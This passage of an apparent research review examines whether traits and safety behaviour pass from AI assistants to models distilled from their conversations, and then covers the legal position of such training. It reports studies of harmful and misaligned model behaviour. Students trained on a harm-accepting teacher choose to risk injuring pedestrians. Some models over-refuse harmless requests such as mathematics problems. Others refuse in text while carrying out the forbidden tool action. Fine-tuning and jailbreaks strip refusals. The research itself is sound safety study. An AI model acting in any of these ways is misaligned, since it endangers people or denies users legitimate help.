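These figures apply to students that start as copies of their teacher, but an open model trained on ChatGPT's replies doesn't start as a copy of ChatGPT. König and colleagues also didn't test altering a random direction, so some of the change might come from disturbing the teacher at all rather than from the particular direction they chose. This is especially possible at the greatest strength, where 19 per cent of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate.

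### Two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used replies much closer to ordinary training data, and its students did not start as copies of the teacher. Tang and Yen first trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B on 22 unfinished sentences, each with two possible endings. One sentence begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During this training, Tang and Yen pushed the model's activations towards the opposite ending to make the intended one robust. Neither teacher's test scores for general ability changed significantly.

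Both teachers and the unaltered Qwen3-32B then answered the same science and reasoning questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that all three had answered correctly. This gave them three datasets with identical questions, correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. They used SFT to train three smaller assistants on each dataset: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

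They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, an AI system that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's replies chose the faster routes, noting that leading organisations had already adopted similar strategies, while the other kept the safe routes. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model avoided harm, and includes a repeat of the experiment with a Mistral teacher.

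| Model tested | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B, the teacher itself** | – | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B student | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| **Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the teacher itself** | – | 21.2 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
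| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| Ministral-8B student | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59 per cent of scenarios after training on one set of correct answers and in 31 per cent after training on the other. This 28-point gap is almost as large as the gap between the teachers, but repeating the training with different random seeds gave smaller gaps of 19 and 23 points. Because Qwen2.5 comes from the same developer as its teacher, Granite is a cleaner test of transfer between families. Its gaps were also large, at 23, 19 and 17 points.

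The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more reluctant to put the operation's goal first when only property was at stake. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 93.5 per cent of such cases before distillation and 85.4 per cent afterwards. It therefore learned, in part, a general reluctance to accept damage. This shift didn't consistently extend to refusing harmful requests.

The Mistral teachers had a weaker influence on their students. The teachers differed by 27 points, but their Granite students were almost identical. Their Ministral students differed by only 6 points despite sharing a developer with the teachers, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee strong transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason. Strong transfer from one teacher is therefore not enough to assume strong transfer from another.

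### Attempts to remove the trait

To find out which words carried the disposition, Tang and Yen had both altered Qwen3 teachers predict the most likely token at each position in the saved replies, given the text before it. They counted a token as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the reply predicted it and the other teacher did not. Only about 2 per cent of tokens qualified, and the most common were function words, punctuation and formatting. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's replies, and never in the other teacher's.

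Excluding these positions from the loss reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, while excluding the same number of random positions gave a gap of 26.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points. The Granite result is fairly convincing because the gap is smaller than in all three original runs, but the Qwen2.5 gap is within the range that different random seeds produced without excluding any positions. The method also needs both teachers' predictions, which a developer with only saved conversations doesn't have.

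Paraphrasing needs only the text, but it worked less well. Before distillation, Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' replies in its own words, then trained the students on the rewrites. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the replies, nearly two thirds of the words taken from divergence positions were divergence tokens again.

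Rewriting the replies also changed how often students avoided harm, but the rewriter's own harm-avoidance score doesn't predict the direction of the change. Ministral rarely avoided harm, and when it rewrote the replies for Qwen2.5-7B, both students avoided harm less often than before distillation, by 10 and 27 points. Granite also avoided harm less often than Qwen2.5-7B, but when it rewrote the unaltered teacher's replies, the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance rose by 19 points.

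Selecting replies with a model can introduce a trait too, even if nobody writes any new text. In a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher scores each pair in an existing preference dataset by

w = [log π(y_w | x, s) − log π(y_l | x, s)] − [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)],

where s is a hidden instruction such as "You love owls". The score is high if the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred reply more strongly than it otherwise would. A student trained with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait, although people or other models wrote every reply beforehand. An AI judge that filters conversations by its own taste might have a milder version of this effect, though Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their pairs on purpose.

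Many developers follow distillation with preference tuning, which could correct the student. Tang and Yen tested this with 5,000 preference pairs in which the better reply was the safer one. DPO raised harm avoidance in every student, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less than students of the unaltered one. The difference shrank only from 15 to 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17 to 7 points for Granite. SFT on 5,000 safety responses, however, lowered harm avoidance to below 8 per cent in all four students.

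Mixing replies from different teachers was more effective. Once half of the replies came from the unaltered Qwen3-32B, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm about as often as one trained only on that teacher's replies. For Granite, the share had to be three quarters. A public dataset with text from several assistants may therefore dilute any one assistant's unusual traits, including the ones a developer wants.

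### Opinions learned from an unbalanced dataset

A teacher can acquire a political leaning from an uneven mix of opinions in its training data, even if nobody deliberately alters the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how this happens and whether the leaning passes to a student. They selected multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then made 11 training sets, with the share of answers from the first group rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

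They trained three base models on these sets using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or by both. To measure a model's leaning, they counted the questions on which its answer matched each group's most common answer, n₁ and n₂, and calculated

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, choosing the Democrats' answer on 72, the Republicans' on 18 and a different option on 10. Its agreement score is 72/90, or 0.8. A score of 0.5 would mean it matched both groups equally often. If 70 per cent of its training answers had been the Democrats', the model would have amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

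All five sequences of training methods amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered in different wording. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full set of answer probabilities, so it was not only the result of models always giving their most probable answer, which turns a 70 per cent probability into a certainty. The amplification was weakest in sequences that ended with GRPO, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training had not covered, the models leaned the same way, but less strongly.

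The leaning was harder to undo with DPO than with SFT. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set brought Llama 3.1 back to equal agreement from any starting point. DPO on a balanced set left the model close to its original leaning, which fits the earlier finding that DPO rarely reverses an ordering its reference model already has.

For the distillation test, Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama 3.1 teachers with opposite leanings. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered common sense, academic knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion. The students were small models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The agreement scores of the two teachers' students differed in the same direction as the teachers' leanings for every student model, test and pair of groups. The leaning also appeared on survey questions that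 the teacher had not been trained on. Transfer was weakest to the Qwen student.

This is useful support for *Imprinting* because the trait, the teachers and the way of creating the trait were all different. But the teachers were very artificial. Apart from their base training, they had learned only to answer survey questions, some from a single group's answers. A commercial assistant's political leaning is a small part of a broad set of habits, and may be much harder to detect in its students.

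### Wrong names and stock phrases

Some traits, such as a model's confusion about its identity, are easy to see. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies the forms this confusion can take, such as claiming to be another model, naming the wrong creator or linking to another company's documentation. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of the 41 models questioned named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

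A student model can pick up its teacher's refusals along with its name. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes tests of Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 with prompts designed to make it contradict its stated identity. Claude-related answers made up 32 per cent of the samples under the study's stricter scoring. The model repeatedly declined to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude. The study concludes that the model had absorbed much of Claude's safety training.

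The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model can give the wrong name without having been trained on another assistant's conversations. Text by or about other assistants is all over the web, so a base model could have picked up the name there. The study itself notes that a model can also make up an identity. A correct name also doesn't show that a model learned little from other assistants. Phi-4, whose developers openly relied on GPT's output, did not have the highest score for identity confusion.

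No one seems to have published measurements of how often students repeat a teacher's stock phrases. The examples are mostly anecdotal, such as the disclaimers that Tunstall and colleagues filtered out of Zephyr's training data. Names and stock phrases are the easiest traits to remove because a developer can search for them, but that search would not detect the 2 per cent of ordinary words that distinguished Tang and Yen's teachers.

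### Would wanted traits carry over as well?

Tang and Yen's method passed on caution as well as recklessness, which gives some reason for optimism to developers who hope their models will pick up an assistant's good judgement. The results for the unaltered teachers are the most relevant, because nobody trained those teachers to have a particular attitude to harm. All three students of the unaltered Qwen3-32B moved towards its rate of 51 per cent, and Granite's rate rose from 24 to 45 per cent.

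The unaltered Mistral teacher, however, avoided harm in 37 per cent of scenarios. Its Qwen2.5 student fell from 35 to 27 per cent and its Ministral student from 14 to 11, both moving further from the teacher. Only its Granite student moved closer. Some of the improvement with Qwen3 may also have come from practice in step-by-step reasoning rather than from the teacher's attitude. An unaltered teacher can evidently change a student's decisions, but these results don't support assuming that the student will come to share the teacher's judgement.

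The comparisons between altered teachers are more reliable evidence of transfer, because only the teacher differed while the questions, the correctness of the answers and the training stayed the same. They are less useful for estimating how large the transfer would be in practice, because Tang and Yen pushed their teachers in opposite directions and Liu and colleagues chose teachers with opposite leanings. Two commercial assistants may differ much less on the same traits.

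None of these studies trained students on ordinary user conversations, where the topics vary with the user and the replies may come from several models. Both differences could weaken the indirect effect. But the assistant also expresses many of its attitudes openly in conversations, as in the warning to the tenant, and the student learns those directly through SFT. Wanted traits probably pass mostly this way. Unwanted traits can too, and even if a developer removes the visible examples, the student may still inherit the trait from replies about something else.

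## Does the copied behaviour hold in situations the conversations did not cover?

Most conversations with an assistant are ordinary, but developers aim much of its safety tuning at rare cases, such as harmful requests, attempts to get the model to break its rules, and harmless questions that look dangerous. A student model trained on these conversations has to generalise from a handful of refusals, so the rare cases are the hardest test of whether it has copied the assistant's behaviour.

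Suppose a collection contains only one refusal about locks, given to a man who asks how to open the door of his ex-partner's flat without a key. The teacher refused because the flat isn't his, but a student can reproduce the refusal just as well by linking it to the words "open the door" and "without a key". SFT on this one example doesn't favour either explanation. If the student links the refusal to the wording, it will refuse to help a tenant who has locked himself out of his own flat. It may also help the first man if he asks, in different words, how to find out when his ex-partner is away. A test on ordinary questions would not reveal either mistake.

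### Refusals that follow the wording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, produced the first of these mistakes, over-refusal, experimentally. They took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and used SFT to train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

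Before training, the model refused 4 per cent of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried most of the weight in training, it still refused 71 per cent, but only 45 per cent of the rewrites furthest from the original wording.

Harmless training examples helped most when they resembled the refused requests. With about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, the model complied with almost no harmful requests but also refused 96 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless examples based on the refused requests, it refused only 1 per cent of the problems and complied with 2 to 8 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. It still refused 59 per cent of the harmless requests in an over-refusal benchmark. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these figures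 are approximate.

A student model doesn't have to inherit its teacher's over-refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, while the student distilled from it did not over-refuse. But the method is a form of on-policy distillation, which can't be done with saved conversations.

### Students of reasoning models

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour in models that had learned to reason step by step, some through distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The table compares their averages with those of matched instruction-tuned models. The toxicity scores come from an automatic classifier, and the other figures are percentages of replies.

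| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped replies, instructions encouraging bias against no particular group | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Private details disclosed on direct request | 86.3 | 81.5 |
| Private details disclosed after examples of disclosure | 96.5 | 49.7 |
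| Private details disclosed after examples of refusal | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Refusals to judge simple moral scenarios | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Refusals to answer questions about events after training | 24.5 | 8.2 |

Toxicity barely changed, while stereotyping at least doubled. Privacy improved in all three conditions, although the abstract lists privacy leaks among the costs of reasoning training in general. The distilled models refused more of the moral questions, declining nearly a third, even though these asked only whether an action was wrong. They refused fewer questions about events they couldn't have known about, where they should have admitted ignorance. On a separate set of hostile prompts, the share handled safely fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

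Distillation may not explain all of these differences. For example, DeepSeek built its distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from a mathematics version of Qwen 2.5, but Kini and colleagues compare it with the general instruction-tuned version, so part of the gap may reflect safety tuning that the distilled model never had.

Kini and colleagues suggest that models become less trustworthy as their KL divergence from the baseline increases. The toxicity results don't fit this pattern well. On those prompts, the distilled model had a slightly higher divergence than one trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346), but the average toxicity of the distilled group was much lower (20.3 against 31.4).

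### The format of the training text

The markers that show who is speaking in a conversation can affect how many refusals carry over from a teacher model to its student during distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with three pairs of instruction-tuned models. The teachers were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and each student was a smaller model from the same family as its teacher.

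Budathoki and colleagues trained the students on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities. They trained one version of each student on text in its usual chat template, which puts markers around each message, and the other on plain text. They then tested both versions in the chat template on four safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the two broadest benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

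| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | Plain-text training | Chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
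| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The students already refused many harmful requests before distillation, so these figures measure how much of that behaviour they lost, not how much they acquired from a teacher. Plain SFT on the same reference answers in the chat template also reduced refusals, raising Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to 53 per cent.

Chat-template training also produced the most useful students, measured by how closely their replies to ordinary instructions matched reference replies. Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template but only to 23.6 with plain text. With half of the examples in each format, the score still reached 29.6, while 39 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests succeeded instead of 51 per cent.

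Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the combination of templates matters more than the student's template, although they conclude that the student's matters most. The large loss appeared only when both the Gemma student and its teacher used the chat template. The SORRY-Bench figure was 18.3 per cent when only the student used it and 16.9 per cent when only the teacher did, both lower than when neither model used it.

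Plain-text training also protects refusals less well than the table suggests. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the models in plain text, the Gemma student trained in plain text complied with 41 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20 per cent before distillation. For Qwen, the plain-text student did slightly worse than the chat-template one. Plain-text training had partly moved the loss of refusals to plain-text prompts, which the main tests didn't use.

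### Other languages

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copying refusals in many languages makes a student safer. The researchers used black-box distillation, training three instruction-tuned students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 new prompts, also in ten languages, six of them absent from the training data. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged unsafe. The figure for o1-mini itself was 3.1 per cent.

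| Student | Before training | All teacher replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen3 less safe, while Llama's small rise was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that "boundary" replies, which are careful answers on sensitive subjects such as controversial history, caused much of the decline. Another model classified about a third of o1-mini's replies as boundary replies. Training on only the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen3 safer than they were before training.

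That is a practical remedy, but boundary replies also show the teacher's judgement most clearly. A student trained only on stock refusals has less chance to learn why one question about a war deserves an answer and another doesn't. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, with or without the boundary replies in their training data.

Safety did not change consistently in the languages missing from the training data. Llama became slightly safer in Swahili and Javanese. Qwen3 became somewhat more fluent in Swahili but gave more unsafe answers. It had given fewer before training more because 87 per cent of its Swahili replies were unusable than because it was cautious.

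Directly tuned models are also inconsistent across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Olmo refused 48 per cent of a set of harmless requests in Czech but 10 per cent in Chinese. Multilingual safety training greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests in two other models. In Basque, which the training left out, the rate fell from 22 per cent to zero for Apertus and to 5 per cent for Llama.

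Some of these models can behave more safely than they usually do. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses each model as its own teacher by giving it extra safety information. Across ten languages, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 20–22 per cent to 0.3–6 per cent in four instruction-tuned models. The models evidently had much of the ability to recognise these requests but often did not use it without a reminder.

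### Long conversations

No one seems to have tested whether distilled students keep refusing in long conversations. They may not, because small collections such as LIMA's contain few dialogues, and splitting long dialogues can separate a late refusal from the messages that led to it.

Models that developers tuned directly become less safe as conversations get longer. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that accept images as well as text and found more harmful replies in dialogues with more turns, although reminders of the safety policy helped. In *SafeTutors* (2026), average harm was 6 to 11 percentage points higher in tutoring conversations than in single replies. These harms were forms of poor teaching, such as discouraging a pupil, rather than failures to refuse.

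Further messages can also correct over-refusal. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), after users clarified that their intentions were harmless, 13 of 14 models became at least as helpful as they were in a single-turn reference test. Claude models lost the least safety in the process, while Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 lost more. Olmo 3 was trained partly on Qwen 3's replies, so it may have inherited this weakness, but the two models could also share it for many other reasons.

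### Using tools

A saved chat shows what an assistant wrote, but an agent also takes actions, such as fetching a web page or sending a message. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether refusals in text carry over to such actions. Seven open models were given 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for opening it. When a model opened the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6 per cent of the time.

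Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless replies, none of which included tool calls. This is close to what a student model gets from saved conversations. Harmful tool use fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still opened the page for at least 95 per cent of harmless requests. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly. The result is preliminary because each model was trained only once, but it shows that training on written refusals can sometimes change a model's actions.

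Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed tool use by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. Tool use therefore seems to depend more on the purpose of a request than on alarming subject matter. But the replacements also changed the vocabulary, so the experiment can't separate meaning from wording.

Other studies find the same gap in models their developers had already tuned. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused in text while carrying out the forbidden action. This happened in 219 cases even when the instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that models carried out up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extends the finding to leading models that control robots, though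 with small samples and only one wording per task.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on models that work with images. As tool results accumulate, the original harmful request becomes less prominent. Repeating the request and image just before the final reply restored some refusals.

Training a model to check the reasons for an action may help more. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 model refused 87 per cent of harmful tasks with explicit safety checks and 59 per cent with only a general space for reasoning. The checks also improved its results on harmless tasks. A developer could have a teacher model write out such checks, but ordinary saved conversations rarely include them.

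### Later fine-tuning, and how to repair it

A student may lose its refusals when someone trains it further for another purpose. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace this concern to Qi and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that training on a few harmful examples could remove a model's safety behaviour, and that entirely harmless data sometimes did too. Qi and colleagues later traced the weakness to the first few tokens of a reply, where safety tuning has most of its effect.

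Training on harmless data could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Suppose a model opens its reply with a refusal for 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Harmless training data contains only helpful openings. If training on it lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 3 for every request, the model will refuse only 49 per cent of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests will fall from 1 to 0.05 per cent, which looks like a slight improvement, so a developer who tests only the new task would miss the drop in refusals of harmful requests.

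Budathoki and colleagues found a similar change inside their student models. After chat-template training, the direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original, where 1 means no change. The separation between the two kinds of request also shrank by about half. After plain-text training, the similarity was 0.99.

Guo and colleagues repair a damaged model by distilling from two teachers. At each token, they minimise

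KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the probability distribution of the model under repair. On harmful requests, q comes from the original aligned model, and on examples of the new task it comes from the fine-tuned model. In practice, they match only the teacher's most probable tokens one by one and treat the rest as a single group.

To test the method, they trained three models on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. Each model then gave harmful replies to 62 or 63 per cent of 700 test prompts. After repair in the models' usual chat templates, the rate fell to 2.4 per cent for Llama 2, 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 and 5.3 for Gemma 2. Accuracy on the database task changed by less than two percentage points. The damage came from deliberately harmful data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method reverses damage from harmless data.

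A developer whose student model learned from a closed assistant can't use that assistant as the safety teacher, because the method needs access to the assistant's output probabilities. The developer can instead save a copy of the student before any further fine-tuning and use the copy as the teacher, but this would restore only the refusals the student had already learned.

### Is a copy shallower than the original?

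Several of these results suggest that a student learns the wording of refusals without the judgement behind them, as one might expect from the superficial alignment hypothesis. Xue and colleagues' model refused mathematics problems, and Zhang and colleagues' Gemma student became far less safe by copying a much safer teacher. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student only on a medical model's harmless replies. The student gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 66 per cent for its teacher and 46 per cent for the untuned model.

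But behaviour learned through direct tuning on human preferences can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the original chat version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts in its own chat template and 18.6 per cent in plain text. For the original Gemma 2, the figure rose from 2.4 per cent to 49.9 per cent in an unfamiliar template. Most of the failures with tools and long conversations also occurred in directly tuned models, so copying can't have caused them. A student model that fails in the same situations as its teacher may have copied the teacher accurately.

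To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a base model on an assistant's conversations and give it and the assistant the same unfamiliar tests. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this, and their students remained less safe than o1-mini. But those students were much less capable than o1-mini and had already had safety tuning, and the choice of replies mattered a great deal. Copying probably makes the behaviour somewhat more fragile, especially when the data contains few refusals or only stock ones, but the experiments don't show how much.

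Choosing a different tuning method doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference tuning in three open models. Training on the reasoning changed how the models computed a refusal. But no method kept refusals from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and allowing small edits to correct the refusals.

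## Who can lawfully object to this use of conversations?

Suppose a researcher trains an open model on 6,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which she downloaded from a public website where users had posted their own conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid their customers to train a competing model this way, but she has never had an account with any of them, and American law gives the companies few other grounds for stopping her. In Europe the users probably have a stronger claim than the companies, because the conversations may contain personal details about the users and people they mention.

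No court appears to have decided a case like hers. Lawyers have to reason from rulings about other kinds of data, including insurance quotes and telephone listings.

### What the providers forbid

Individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Businesses sign a separate agreement, whose May 2025 version contains a similar ban. Claude users accept either Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) or its *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google (2026) puts its ban in the general terms for all its services, and developers who build on Gemini also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. The table gives the central words of each ban.

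| Provider and customers | Forbidden use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI, businesses | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" |
| Anthropic, individuals | "To develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models |
| Anthropic, businesses | "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
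| Google, all users | "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models" |
| Google, Gemini developers | "to develop models that compete with the Services" |

Google's general ban is the broadest, because it isn't limited to competing models. Read literally, it would cover a spam filter trained on Gemini's replies. OpenAI lets business customers train models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute those models. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows classifiers, summarisation tools and search tools that don't compete with the company's own models, but not general-purpose chatbots. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which seems to rule out the summarisation tools it allows.

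None of these clauses exempts academic research. The researcher's model would be a general-purpose chatbot, so Anthropic's ban would clearly cover it if she were a customer.

Anthropic also forbids customers from helping someone else train a competing model, a restriction that OpenAI's clause for individuals does not mention. A customer could therefore be in breach for posting Claude's replies specifically to supply a rival developer, but almost certainly not for posting a conversation to show friends.

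### Why the contract stops with the customer

A contract binds the people who agreed to it, a principle lawyers call privity. Tiwari, a law student who surveyed distillation law for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in November 2026, considers contracts the most direct tool providers have, but points out that they don't bind someone who gets the replies second-hand.

An American appeals court explained the principle in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on a CD-ROM with a licence that forbade commercial use. Copyright didn't protect the listings, but the court still held a buyer to the licence because he had accepted it. The court added that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street, and the researcher is in much the same position.

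Google may be able to get around this because its terms apply to anyone who uses any of its services, with or without an account. In Google's view, a researcher who has ever used Google Search has therefore agreed not to develop models from Gemini's replies. But American courts don't always enforce terms that users never had to acknowledge, and Google would probably have to show that the researcher had reasonable notice of them.

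Even a researcher with a ChatGPT account could argue that the ban does not cover other people's conversations. OpenAI defines "Output" as what a customer receives in response to their own input, and under its business agreement, replies to other users are not the customer's output. The argument is plausible but untested, and an arbitrator might give more weight to the clause's evident purpose.

A provider could also accuse the researcher of causing someone else to breach a contract with it. It would normally have to show that she knew about the contract and acted to bring about the breach. Asking customers to collect replies for her might cause a breach, but downloading conversations that users have already posted doesn't.

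Her position would be much weaker if she requested new replies from the assistant, as developers of open models now often do, because she would then be a customer and the ban would apply to her directly.

Even then, the provider might struggle to enforce its terms of use. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholar Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argue that copyright protects few of a model's outputs, so the provider has little to license and must rely on contract law, which in the United States is state law. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create something equivalent to copyright. Lemley and Henderson note that the doctrine applies even to facts in a written work, although nobody can copyright a fact. They expect it to apply to machine-written text too,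 but acknowledge that no case has directly decided this.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that copied public posts against its terms. A federal court in California dismissed the claims, partly because X was trying to control posts that belonged to its users. AI providers are in a similar position if they give users ownership of the replies and then try to control how they are used. But one district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and *ProCD* favours the provider, since the court enforced a contract over data that copyright didn't protect. Providers may therefore be able to enforce their bans, but this is uncertain.

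No provider had gone to court to enforce such a ban when Lemley and Henderson wrote in late 2024. Tiwari's survey two years later cites no ruling on distillation either. But OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, which rarely produces a public decision, so providers may have brought claims against customers that were never reported.

The damages may also be small. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer who spent $500 on replies in that period would therefore usually owe at most $500 in damages, although Anthropic could still close the account and ask a court to order the customer to stop. OpenAI can claim lost profits if a customer breaches its ban on competing models. Its agreement has a similar 12-month limit on total liability, but the limit doesn't apply to wilful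 misconduct, which could well include knowingly training a rival model.

### Does anyone own the replies?

Copyright would suit the providers much better than contract, because it also binds people who aren't their customers. But in the United States it probably doesn't protect the assistant's replies. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright requires a human author, and upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which the applicant had named a machine as the only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

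The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case, which Tiwari describes as having cemented the ruling, left the ruling in place but didn't endorse the lower court's reasoning. *Thaler* doesn't settle how much a person must contribute to become the author of text written with AI. A user who rewrote half of the assistant's letter may own the parts he wrote. The rule weakens the provider's claim to the ordinary replies in the researcher's collection, because the provider neither wrote them by hand nor gave detailed instructions for each one.

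Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, adds that distillation copies behaviour rather than text, and that copyright doesn't protect methods or functional processes. This describes the finished student well, but not its training. The researcher copies the full text of every conversation to her computer and trains the student to reproduce the replies. If copyright protected the replies, she would need permission or an exception before copying them. Her defence in the United States therefore depends mainly on the replies having no copyright.

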